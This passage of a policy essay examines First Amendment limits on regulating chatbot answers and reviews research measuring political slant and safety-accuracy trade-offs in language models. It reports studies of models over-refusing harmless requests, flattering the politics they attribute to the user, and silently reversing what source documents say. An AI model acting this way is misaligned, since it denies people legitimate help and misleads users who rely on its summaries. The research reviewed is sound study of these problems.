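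The proposal contains no such survey. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, adds that the proposal identifies no false advertisement and no deceived consumer. The same test can easily support the opposite position. EPIC says reasonable consumers expect companies to follow civil-rights laws, including state laws on AI bias, and cites a poll in which 75 percent of people wanted companies to prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing doesn't discriminate. But the poll measures what people want from the law, not what they think an ordinary chatbot does.

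A good survey could establish that users expect accuracy, but someone would still have to decide which answers were accurate. The FTC's commissioners would decide first, when they chose whom to investigate. A judge might later overrule them, but by then the company might have changed its chatbot to avoid the cost of defending itself.

The joint comment gives two reasons to doubt that federal officials would judge reliably. The White House has said that a former cybersecurity official "falsely and baselessly" denied that the 2020 election was stolen. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention calls the statement that vaccines don't cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", although the World Health Organization's vaccine-safety committee reached that conclusion after reviewing 31 primary studies and five meta-analyses. The FTC may never act against a chatbot for giving the better-supported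 answer on either subject. But its theory gives companies little assurance that it won't, and a later administration could use the same theory against answers about climate change.

The groups also accuse the government of favoritism for treating xAI leniently and Anthropic with hostility. This comparison is only partly fair. President Trump did call Anthropic "woke", but their dispute began because the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, which has little to do with slanted answers.

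Officials have more freedom when they buy chatbots for their own use. Even the joint commenters say the federal order on "woke AI" may well be lawful for government purchases, since a government can choose what speech it adopts as its own. But in 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government couldn't require American groups to adopt its position on prostitution as a condition of receiving money for AIDS work. By analogy, an agency could ask for a neutral chatbot for its staff, but it would have a weaker legal case for rejecting a vendor because of the politics of the vendor's consumer chatbot.

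### What the same law means for safety rules

People who want safety laws and invoke the First Amendment against the FTC also have to apply it to those laws. If a chatbot's answers are protected speech, so are some answers that a safety regulator would like to prevent. How much the First Amendment limits a safety law depends on what the law requires developers to do.

**Testing.** A law that only requires testing is probably the safest legally. Like a crash-test requirement, it regulates what a company does before selling a product, and it doesn't make the company tell the public anything. Adding other demands raises the risk. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think mandatory publication of benchmark scores would raise First Amendment concerns today, because many benchmarks don't measure what they are supposed to. A rule that let officials hold back a model until they approved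 its answers would be worse. Courts call this a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before anyone has spoken, and presume it unconstitutional.

The legal risk of requiring a test also depends on what it tests for. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online services assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful material. The court objected that the state was making companies judge lawful speech on its behalf. A test of whether a chatbot can help make nerve gas looks much more likely to survive a court challenge than a test for "harmful misinformation".

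A duty to publish a safety plan compels speech, so it is more open to legal challenge than a duty to test privately. The best precedent for a challenger is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the same appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. The court thought the law forced the companies to give opinions on controversial subjects. A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise forces it to give an opinion on how likely a catastrophe is.

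California can reasonably answer that SB 53 mostly requires a company to describe procedures that it chooses itself. Whether a model can help someone make a weapon is also a more factual question than what counts as hate speech. The law would probably survive a court challenge, although Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF note that courts haven't settled how far *Zauderer* extends.

Among safety laws, one that requires chatbots to refuse certain requests is the most open to a First Amendment challenge, because it tells a developer which answers its chatbot may not give. Courts would normally apply strict scrutiny, which means the government must have a compelling purpose and restrict no more speech than necessary. Preventing mass death is clearly a compelling purpose. It is harder to write a rule that blocks answers to a terrorist without also blocking answers to a chemistry student.

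Two cases suggest that a narrow rule could survive a First Amendment challenge. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to designated terrorist groups. In 1997 a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers to proceed. But the first case concerned help knowingly given to a terrorist group, and in the second the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help murderers. A chatbot developer usually knows nothing about the user and wants no one to get hurt. Lawmakers would do best to limit the rule to the expert weapons help that SB 53's definition covers.

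A duty to refuse false answers would almost certainly fail in court. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and rejected the idea that speech loses First Amendment protection just because it is false. SB 53 avoids most of this problem because it doesn't require chatbots to refuse anything.

### What fraud, product and defamation law can do

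People who oppose government judgments about truth generally accept lawsuits over particular injuries. Fraud law covers a seller who lies about what an AI product can do. Product-liability law covers dangerous design, and Conway let Garcia's product-liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Under that distinction, a court could, for instance, examine missing age checks without ruling on a chatbot's opinions. The distinction is harder to apply when the alleged defect is that the chatbot said something terrible.

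Defamation law covers false statements of fact that damage someone's reputation. Under it, courts judge whether an answer is true, but only one answer at a time and only when the injured person sues. A plaintiff must usually show that someone else received the statement, that the defendant was at fault and that harm resulted. Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer, would have trouble meeting the first requirement in an American court if no one else had seen the answer.

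Plaintiffs in the American cases have so far had little success in court. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist checked the claim and didn't publish it. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, finding that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, that Walters hadn't shown fault, and that he had suffered no damages. OpenAI's warnings about errors helped its case, which weakens the argument that defamation law will make chatbots more accurate.

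Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger kind of claim. It sued Google in 2025 because an AI summary in search results contained the false statement that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers canceled contracts as a result. By late 2025, no American defamation suit over an AI answer appeared to have reached a jury.

Private suits can also affect a chatbot's politics. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 after its chatbot falsely said he had taken part in the January 6 attack on the Capitol. Meta settled that August and agreed to take his advice on reducing political bias in its AI, although his suit was over a false statement of fact and no court had ordered such a step. FIRE had warned two months earlier that people could use litigation to make developers remove views they dislike. Starbuck sued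 Google in October over other false answers.

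## Whether political neutrality can be measured

Meta agreed to take Robby Starbuck's advice on reducing political bias in its AI, but without a way to measure that bias, nobody can check whether it has shrunk. Federal agencies have the same problem when they apply the neutrality half of the Unbiased AI Principles, because Vought's instructions set no passing score. Andrew Hall, a Stanford political scientist who studies slant in AI models, wrote in *AI's Political Architecture*, on the blog freesystems, that technology executives will effectively choose the models' politics until better tools exist.

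Researchers and companies use at least five kinds of test. The tests often disagree about the same chatbot, mostly because they define neutrality differently.

### Political questionnaires

The oldest method is to give a chatbot a political quiz written for people. The best-known quiz is the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements to agree or disagree with and places the respondent on an economic scale and a social scale.

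Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave the Political Compass quiz to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with 25 questions from another political quiz and 1,540 from Pew Research Center national surveys. All six models scored left of center on all three sets of questions. Their average Political Compass scores ranged from −0.42 to −1.23, where −2 is the far left and +2 the far right. On the 500 survey questions that most divide Americans, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' 70 to 77 percent of the time.

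A chatbot is neutral by this test if it expresses centrist opinions or none. This is an odd standard for a product that people mostly use for other purposes, and the quizzes also have faults. Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 right-leaning statements in the Political Compass Test and 20 left-leaning ones, so a respondent who tends to agree with everything scores further right. The models still scored left, which makes their lean more believable. Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, reversed the wording of a 200-question quiz and found unexpected shifts in most models, possibly because similar questions had appeared in their training data.

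A single score also leaves out the range of positions a model will argue for. In *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) had 27 models write essays on the Political Compass statements, first with no assigned role and then as various extremists. GPT-5-mini's default was well to the left, at −6.2 on an economic scale from −10 to +10, but its essays across all roles covered 62.5 percent of the compass. DeepSeek-R1's default was closer to the center, at −1.4, and its essays covered only 1.3 percent. DeepSeek-R1 would therefore suit someone who wants a chatbot without opinions, but GPT-5-mini would be more useful for arguing an unpopular view.

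### Votes in parliament

Real votes avoid some of the problems with quizzes, because nobody picked the questions to measure ideology. For *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. They removed the persuasive preambles, told each model to vote for or against, and compared its votes with the parties' votes.

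In all three countries, the models' answers were closest to the positions of left-wing and green parties and furthest from those of right-conservative and far-right parties. On a scale of cultural attitudes, however, they were closer to the Dutch Christian Democrats than to the green left.

Chen and colleagues then put a party's name on each motion without changing the text, and calculated an "entity bias index" for each party:

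EBI(x) = average of [R(x, i) − R(−, i)] × 100%

The index compares how often a model supports motions when a given party is named as their proposer with how often it supports the same motions when no party is named. If a model supports 600 of 1,000 motions with no party named, but only 540 when they are attributed to a conservative party, the index for that party is −6 percent. In all three countries, GPT-4o mini supported motions less often when they were attributed to right-wing parties.

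The two halves of this study measure different kinds of neutrality. The voting record shows where a model's positions fall among a country's parties. It has a weakness similar to the quizzes', because a model biased toward saying yes will tend to agree with whichever parties vote yes most often. The index comes closer to measuring even-handedness, and I'd trust it more as a measure of unfair treatment because the motion is identical and only the name differs.

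### Mirrored requests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a direct test of even-handedness that uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same request from opposing political sides. The requests range from ones for persuasive essays to ones for funny stories. A grader, in this case Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the two answers for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that writes three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other scores badly. The grader also records how often answers acknowledge opposing views and how often the model refuses.

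In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. Anthropic ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt and the other models with one, so small differences in score mean little.

Scores have risen since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, reports a score of 98.3 percent without a system prompt, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5. The refusal rate fell from 5.1 percent to 2.1 percent. Most of the gain came from requests for humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user.

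A high score doesn't mean any single answer is balanced. In the 2025 test, Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46 percent of its answers, more than any other model, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 35 percent. The test also covers only American politics, and only one answer at a time, so it would miss a slant that builds up over a long conversation.

### Slanted questions

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests whether a chatbot stays objective when the user doesn't. It uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from angrily liberal through neutral to angrily conservative. On immigration, one user asks how the border affects security and the economy, while another says the country is being invaded and asks why the army isn't there.

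A grading model looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's anger or slant
- presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own
- covering one side where several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for only one
- refusing a political question without good reason

The final score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.107 and OpenAI's o3 scored 0.138, while the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on angry ones. Angry liberal questions moved the answers further from neutrality than angry conservative ones did.

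OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If 1 percent of answers were political, for example, up to 1 percent of those could be biased. The test also left out web search.

### Readers' ratings

Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer gave 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had Americans judge the slant of the answers in head-to-head comparisons, without naming the models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 people. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favored Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to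 the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

Instructing chatbots to be neutral made their answers seem noticeably less slanted, particularly to Republicans. This suggests developers can reduce perceived slant without retraining a model.

Here neutrality means that readers don't notice a political lean. This sense matters most for public trust, and because the parties agree, the result is hard to dismiss as partisan complaint. But readers can miss omissions, and they may mistake an unwelcome fact for slant. The researchers doubt that such mistakes explain their result, since their questions mostly involved values, which facts alone can't settle.

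### How one set of answers can pass and fail

Suppose a tester asks two chatbots the same ten political questions, once posing as a liberal and once as a conservative, and gets 20 answers from each chatbot. A panel rates every answer from −3 (strongly left) to +3 (strongly right). Chatbot A gives everyone mildly left-leaning answers, and chatbot B gives each user answers that match the user's politics.

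| | Each answer to the liberal | Each answer to the conservative | Average of all 20 | Gap between users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Chatbot B | −2 | +2 | 0 | 4 |

If the rule requires the average to be within half a point of zero, B passes and A fails. The results are reversed if it requires two users' answers to be within half a point of each other, which is roughly what Fisher and colleagues call uniform neutrality.

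B's average also depends on who is asking. If 15 of the 20 answers had gone to liberals, the average would have been −1, the same as A's, even though B's behavior hadn't changed. If B took a tester for a liberal, the tester would record −2.

### When the model guesses who is asking

Real models behave a bit like chatbot B. Törnberg and Schimmel repeated their questions with one added sentence, in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican who wanted the model's view. The models had sided with Democrats on 70–77 percent of the 500 divisive questions, but with the added sentence they did so on only 14–43 percent. Five of the six models moved right of center on the Political Compass. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the answers barely changed. By their main measure, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left.

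The researchers think the models already assume the tester is on the left. When they gave no identity and asked which answer the person asking wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic option 75 percent of the time. Asked to describe that person, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94 percent of replies. So an audit partly measures sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the views it attributes to the user.

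There is strong evidence that models adapt to the user, but much weaker evidence that they lean left only to please academics. When the asker claimed to be a retiree or an "ordinary American", the answers moved right by about 0.03 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.47 when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. Unless the models also treat retirees as liberals, ordinary users would presumably get most of the default lean too. Some models may also have treated "as a conservative Republican" as a request for a conservative answer. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that this can't be the whole explanation, but accept that it probably contributes.

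Wording has a similar effect. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side the model took in 16.9 percent of pairs for models with freely available weights and 4.2 percent for closed models.

The effect seems to be much smaller in ordinary use. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans put the same questions to their own ChatGPT accounts just before the November midterms, with the chatbot's memory of past conversations switched on and then off. In the preliminary results, memory moved the answers toward the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale.

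For compliance testing, this means an agency can't rely on a score from one set of prompts. A vendor could choose phrasing that makes its model look neutral, and an official who disliked the vendor could choose phrasing that makes it look biased. A fairer test would word each question as several kinds of user would ask it, and report both the average slant and how much the slant differs between users. It should also include requests that look like ordinary conversation, because a developer could train a model to answer multiple-choice questions blandly.

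### Who grades the answers

Most of these tests use one AI model to grade another, because paying people to read thousands of answers after every update would cost too much. Model graders are at least consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 percent of Anthropic's even-handedness judgments, while human graders agreed only 85 percent of the time in a similar exercise. The two models differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

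Other graders disagree far more. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) had four models rate articles about 1,394 politicians from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. DeepSeek rated 86.9 percent of the articles neutral, while Claude rated 25 percent of the same articles neutral. If a law required 80 percent of articles to be neutral, these articles would pass with DeepSeek as the grader and fail with Claude. Yet all four graders, including Grok, found Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia, so comparisons between two products may be more reliable than any absolute score.

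Graders can also have a political slant. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labeled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2 percent of far-left content but only 2.0 percent of far-right content.

### When balance conflicts with accuracy

The evidence overwhelmingly shows that human activity is the main cause of recent warming, so giving both sides equal space would mislead readers. But evidence alone can't settle whether a country should tax carbon. Economists can estimate what the tax would do to emissions and fuel prices, but they can't say how much a poor family's heating bill should count against the welfare of people born in 2090. A balanced answer about the tax is also more accurate, because the disagreement is partly about values.

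A test of even-handedness can penalize accuracy on questions of settled fact. Anthropic's test has nine pairs of requests for each of its 150 topics. If ten topics concerned settled facts, and a model honestly gave weaker evidence for the false side each time, it would fail 90 pairs and could score at most about 93 percent. A model that invented good evidence for the false side could score 100 percent.

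Both companies try to avoid this. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and OpenAI penalizes one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist. These exceptions are sensible, but someone has to decide which questions are settled. On subjects such as medical treatment for transgender teenagers, whether the question is settled is a large part of the political dispute.

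Training a model to be truthful might itself make it lean left, a concern Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) raised in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They trained several reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during post-training, on true and false statements about mostly nonpolitical subjects. They then had the models score thousands of matched pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements. The models tended to give the left-wing statements higher scores. The gap was large on climate, energy and labor unions, and small or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

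On climate, the simplest explanation is that left-wing statements more often match the scientific evidence. That doesn't work for labor unions, where most of the disagreement is about values. The reward models may instead have learned that true statements tend to sound like textbooks or official reports, and then given higher scores to political statements written in the same style.

These models were small by current standards, and no one seems to have directly replicated or rebutted the result using the reward models behind today's chatbots. Later evidence is indirect and mixed. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots made more false claims when arguing for right-wing candidates, which fits the idea that models associate truth with the left. But Mythos 5.1 was more even-handed than Mythos 5, and their net scores on factual questions differed by no more than the margin of error. A developer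 can apparently improve even-handedness without losing much accuracy, at least when most of the test concerns values.

### Whether full neutrality is possible

Fisher and colleagues think that no chatbot can be completely neutral, whatever the test. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Whether an act is neutral depends on what one compares it with. Taking no position favors the stronger side, but helping the weaker side catch up means no longer treating the two alike.
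2. A chatbot can't avoid the choice by staying out of politics, because people disagree about which subjects are political, and even ordinary words can signal a side.
3. Political leanings also enter through training and through users' questions, and nobody can remove them all.
4. Complete neutrality is therefore impossible, but some chatbots still come closer to it than others, so developers should choose an approximation that suits the purpose.

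The first step is the most important, and it is convincing. It means that no developer can comply with a law that requires "neutrality" without naming a baseline. But even if perfect neutrality is impossible, regulators could still act against clear bias, just as a court can remove a judge who rules for his friends even though no judge is perfectly impartial.

Fisher and colleagues' approximations of neutrality apply at three levels. Reasonable pluralism applies to individual answers, while uniform neutrality and disclosure apply to the whole system. At the third level, a society can rely on having many chatbots with different leanings, as it does with newspapers. This helps only people who use more than one chatbot or at least know which way theirs leans.

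### Which claims of slant hold up

The best-supported claim is that most leading chatbots lean left by default when they have to take a side. Tests using quizzes, parliamentary votes and readers from both parties all support it, and these methods have different weaknesses. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a more extreme example from a test of voting advice. The research studio Convovo asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races and forbade them to hedge. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat 97 percent of the time.

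Grok 4.7 picked the Republican 92 percent of the time, so the left-wing default isn't universal. In Sweden, researchers collected about 148,000 texts from six models on 107 political issues before the 2026 election. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender, while the other five were usually near the middle of Swedish politics. Because the two tests used such different methods, together they make a fairly good case that Grok is unusual.

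It is much less clear how far the default lean affects the answers people normally get. OpenAI objected that Convovo had used its developer interface and that the result didn't reflect ChatGPT. The Algorithms+Elections Project's results support that objection, since ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. The Swedish models could also write balanced answers, while Chen and colleagues' older and mostly smaller models had to vote yes or no.

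Rankings of companies also depend on the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash tied for furthest left in Törnberg and Schimmel's Political Compass scores. But the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first for even-handedness, and readers had rated Google's models the most neutral. Grok 4 scored almost as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro for even-handedness, although a later version of Grok chose Republicans in nearly every race.

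None of the five tests can show intent, so an agency enforcing the federal ban on intentional partisan judgments would still need the developer's internal records.

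## Whether safety and accuracy conflict inside the model

An examiner who finds a slanted or missing answer may be looking at a side effect of safety training. Some critics of safety work go further and assume that every gain in safety costs some truth. Experiments on language models support this only in part, and the cost depends on how the developer makes the model safer. Safety work can reduce accuracy in at least three ways:

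- Withholding: the model could give a true answer but refuses.
- Silent change: the model answers, but it alters what a source said and doesn't tell the user.
- Removal: the developer keeps dangerous material out of the training text, so the model never learns it.

A user who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere, but she gets no warning when a model silently changes a source. If the model never learned a fact, it may guess confidently.

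### True answers behind refusals

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, tested whether models that refuse a question know the answer. They gave 26 models 864 questions from two opinion surveys and asked about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Only 29 of the questions concerned subjects that safety training commonly targets, such as homosexuality and domestic violence. The researchers scored each answer by its distance from the average answer in the country's survey:

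score = 1 − |model's answer − survey average| / (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

Accuracy here means how closely a model's answer matches the average survey answer in a country, whether or not the people surveyed are right. If the scale runs from 1 to 4 and the survey average is 3.2, a model that answers 2 scores 1 − 1.2/3, or 0.6.

The clearest results come from OLMo-3 32B, because its developer has released copies from successive stages of post-training:

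| Stage of post-training | Refusals of sensitive questions | Score on the sensitive questions it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| Preference training | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

In preference training, the model learns from comparisons between answers. Refusals nearly quadrupled over the three stages, but the answers the model still gave got no worse. The final version would answer 643 out of 1,000 sensitive questions, compared with 907 after the first stage.

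A steady score could be misleading if the model had learned to skip questions it would have got wrong. The researchers therefore looked at the probabilities each model assigned to the possible answers when it refused. Across the models, these implied answers scored 0.718 on average, while the answers models gave freely to sensitive questions scored 0.690. The researchers call this the "alignment veto". They also found an internal signal that controls refusal, and when they suppressed it, a model gave the answer its probabilities had implied.

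The difference between 0.718 and 0.690 is small, and the two figures are based partly on different questions. The difference also didn't hold up when the researchers added more questions that other models had rated as sensitive. The study is good evidence that refusal can leave knowledge intact, but weak evidence that models generally refuse the questions they know best.

Fewer refusals wouldn't fix every bad answer either. On nine of the 29 sensitive questions, mostly about gender equality, the models answered readily, but their answers were far from the survey results. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions hardly more often than harmless ones and had the best score on them, so a developer doesn't have to accept many refusals to get accurate answers.

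### Refusing harmless requests

Refusals are worth their cost if they stop dangerous help, but a high refusal rate turns out to be a poor sign of that. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 models with freely available weights and measured two rates for each. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model declines, and the harmful-compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer. These are five of the models on one set of test requests:

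| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across the 21 models, the correlation between over-refusal and unsafe answers was −0.032, practically zero. If safety always required over-refusal, models that refused more harmless requests would have given fewer unsafe answers. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures. Airavata, a model developed for India, refused two-fifths of the harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones.

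Many of the wrongly refused requests involved persuasion, political disagreement or socially sensitive subjects. Llama-3-8B declined to help build a website for debatable content focused on free speech. It also rejected a message from someone who was proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. A user could easily take such refusals for political bias.

The harmful-compliance figures are less certain than the over-refusal figures. Al Hasan and Biswas used two other models to label the answers, and these agreed well about refusals but much less about which answers were unsafe. Most of the 21 models tested are also small or fairly old.

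A zero correlation across models doesn't rule out a trade-off within each one. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, found one when they trained three models to refuse harmful requests. They mixed 20,000 ordinary examples with 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models learned to refuse more than 90 percent of harmful requests, but all three also refused more than 20 percent of harmless requests that looked harmful. A typical example is a question about how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program.

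Lu and colleagues explain the problem with a simple relation:

change in the chance of refusing x′ ∝ K(x′, x)

Training the model to refuse harmful requests also made it refuse harmless requests that resembled them, because the two kinds were similar inside the model. This similarity was measured roughly by how far an adjustment made for one request also affects the other, and ordinary safety training barely changed it.

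Before safety training, they add a stage that teaches the model to represent harmful requests differently from harmless ones that resemble them. They report that this reduces over-refusal while keeping the benefits of safety training, with little loss of general ability. If that holds for larger models, much over-refusal results from flaws in how developers teach refusal, as Qwen's results already suggest.

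### How models rewrite sources they disagree with

Silent changes to sources are harder to detect than refusals, because someone has to compare the answer with the original. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, using 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair are identical except for one claim, which each presents as the conclusion of a large scientific study. For instance, one document says that infants should sleep on their backs, and the other says on their stomachs. The researchers asked each model to summarize each document in one sentence.

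A summary was faithful if it reported the claim as the document made it. A model could also add a clearly separate note that the claim was wrong. For each model the researchers then calculated a "FaithGap":

FaithGap = FaithRate(confirming) − FaithRate(opposing)

FaithRate is the percentage of a model's summaries that are faithful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a FaithRate of 99.0 percent on confirming documents, which make claims the model agrees with, and 66.7 percent on opposing documents, which make claims it disagrees with. The gap was 32.3 percentage points.

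The researchers tested 22 models, counting versions from different stages of training separately. All had a gap, ranging from 3.8 points for a small model trained without safety examples to 32.3 for Claude. Larger models tended to have larger gaps. The gap was 7.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 26.1 for the 70-billion-parameter version. One would expect the opposite if the models were just making mistakes. A more capable model is better at noticing that a document is wrong, and apparently more likely to act on what it notices.

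However, the FaithGap counts open disagreement as well as silent change. More than half of Claude's unfaithful summaries of opposing documents were refusals, which a user can see. After preference training, the open model Tulu-3 70B stated the opposite of the document's claims in 46.9 percent of its summaries of opposing documents on safety-related subjects. It gave no sign that it had changed anything, so a user would have more reason to worry about it than about Claude, even though its overall gap was slightly smaller.

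GPT-4o sometimes did the same even when the researchers told it to report only what the document stated. One document claimed that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose. GPT-4o's summary described a study that had found consistent evidence against the claim. The summary was accurate about radiation but unfaithful to the document. That might not matter to a student who wants to know about radiation, but it would matter to a lawyer who needs to know what the other side's expert wrote, or a health official tracking false claims.

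The rates of silent reversal probably overstate what happens in ordinary use, because Zahraei and colleagues wrote their documents to sound as credible as possible. When they gave seven models 328 real social-media posts containing health misinformation, only two of 4,592 responses silently reversed the claim. They still classed 37 to 46 percent of the direct summaries as unfaithful, mostly because of hedging, such as writing that a post "claims" something. This standard is strict, since a careful human editor would often write "claims" too. The researchers also had no matching set of true posts, so they couldn't tell whether the models hedged more because the posts were false.

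### Why the gap grows during training

Zahraei and colleagues measured the FaithGap at successive stages of post-training for four models whose developers had released the intermediate versions. The gaps are in percentage points:

| Model | After imitating examples | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
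| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

In every case the gap at least doubled during preference training. The researchers suspect that in many training pairs, the answer marked as worse accurately reported a harmful claim. The model would then learn to treat repeating such a claim as a serious error and misreporting a document as a minor one.

Researchers trained small models with and without safety examples to test how much the examples contribute to the gap. Removing them reduced the gap on safety-related subjects from 40.4 to 32.9 points, but the overall gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 because the gap on mathematics and plain facts grew. The average score on safety tests dropped from 80.1 to 48.4. Giving up safety training would therefore make a model much less safe and only slightly more faithful.

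Training for accuracy may be part of the cause. Zahraei and colleagues tested the reward model that scored Tulu-3's answers during post-training. They gave it pairs of answers written from templates, one that reported a document faithfully and one that corrected it. The reward model scored the faithful answer higher in 97.4 percent of pairs on contested subjects, but in only 23.1 percent of pairs on simple falsehoods, such as the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. For simple falsehoods, the training signal therefore usually favored correcting the document. A law that demanded only accuracy could push developers to reward such corrections even more.

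Instructing models to report only what the document said is a partial remedy. It raised GPT-4o's rate of faithful summaries of opposing documents from 78.6 to 96.1 percent, and DeepSeek-V3's from 83.2 to 97.0 percent, but four of the 15 models did worse with the instruction. One of them, Gemma-3 12B, had often summarized a false claim faithfully and then added a separate warning. The instruction barred any added judgment, including these warnings, and the model began to distort the claims instead.

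Retraining worked better for Tulu-3 8B. The researchers repeated its preference training with pairs in which the faithful summary was the preferred answer, and the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They didn't measure whether the retrained model became less safe, so it is too early to call this a solution.

### What this implies about political steering

The FTC's theory that undisclosed steering is deceptive depends on companies steering deliberately. These experiments confirm that post-training can make a model change what a source says without telling the user. But the same models also changed documents about determinants and derivatives, in which no company has a political interest, so an undisclosed change is poor evidence of an ideological aim.

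The effect nearly disappeared on political subjects. The researchers pooled 102 pairs about politics with 204 about history, morality and unsettled science. When they asked only for a summary, the gap for this group ranged from −3.9 to +2.6 points across the 22 models and averaged −0.4. In one pair, one document said that immigration often boosts economic growth and the other said that it reduces wages and raises unemployment. If companies had trained their models to suppress conservative claims about policy, one would expect to see it in documents like these.

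This is fairly strong evidence against widespread steering of that kind, but it has limits. The researchers didn't publish a separate gap for the political pairs, so the pooled figure could hide a small political effect. They also counted claims about race, religion and other social groups as safety-related, and the average gap across all safety-related claims was 30.7 points. Most of the claims about social groups were crude, such as that Muslims are criminal and dangerous. But models trained on crude examples may also distort more moderate claims about crime or religion, which are a large part of real political argument.

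The other limit is that a model can score as even-handed on this measure and still summarize documents unfaithfully. When asked to reason step by step before summarizing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarized fewer than a third of the documents on contested subjects, and it often described them as fabricated or hypothetical. Its gap remained near zero because it treated both sides' documents this way.

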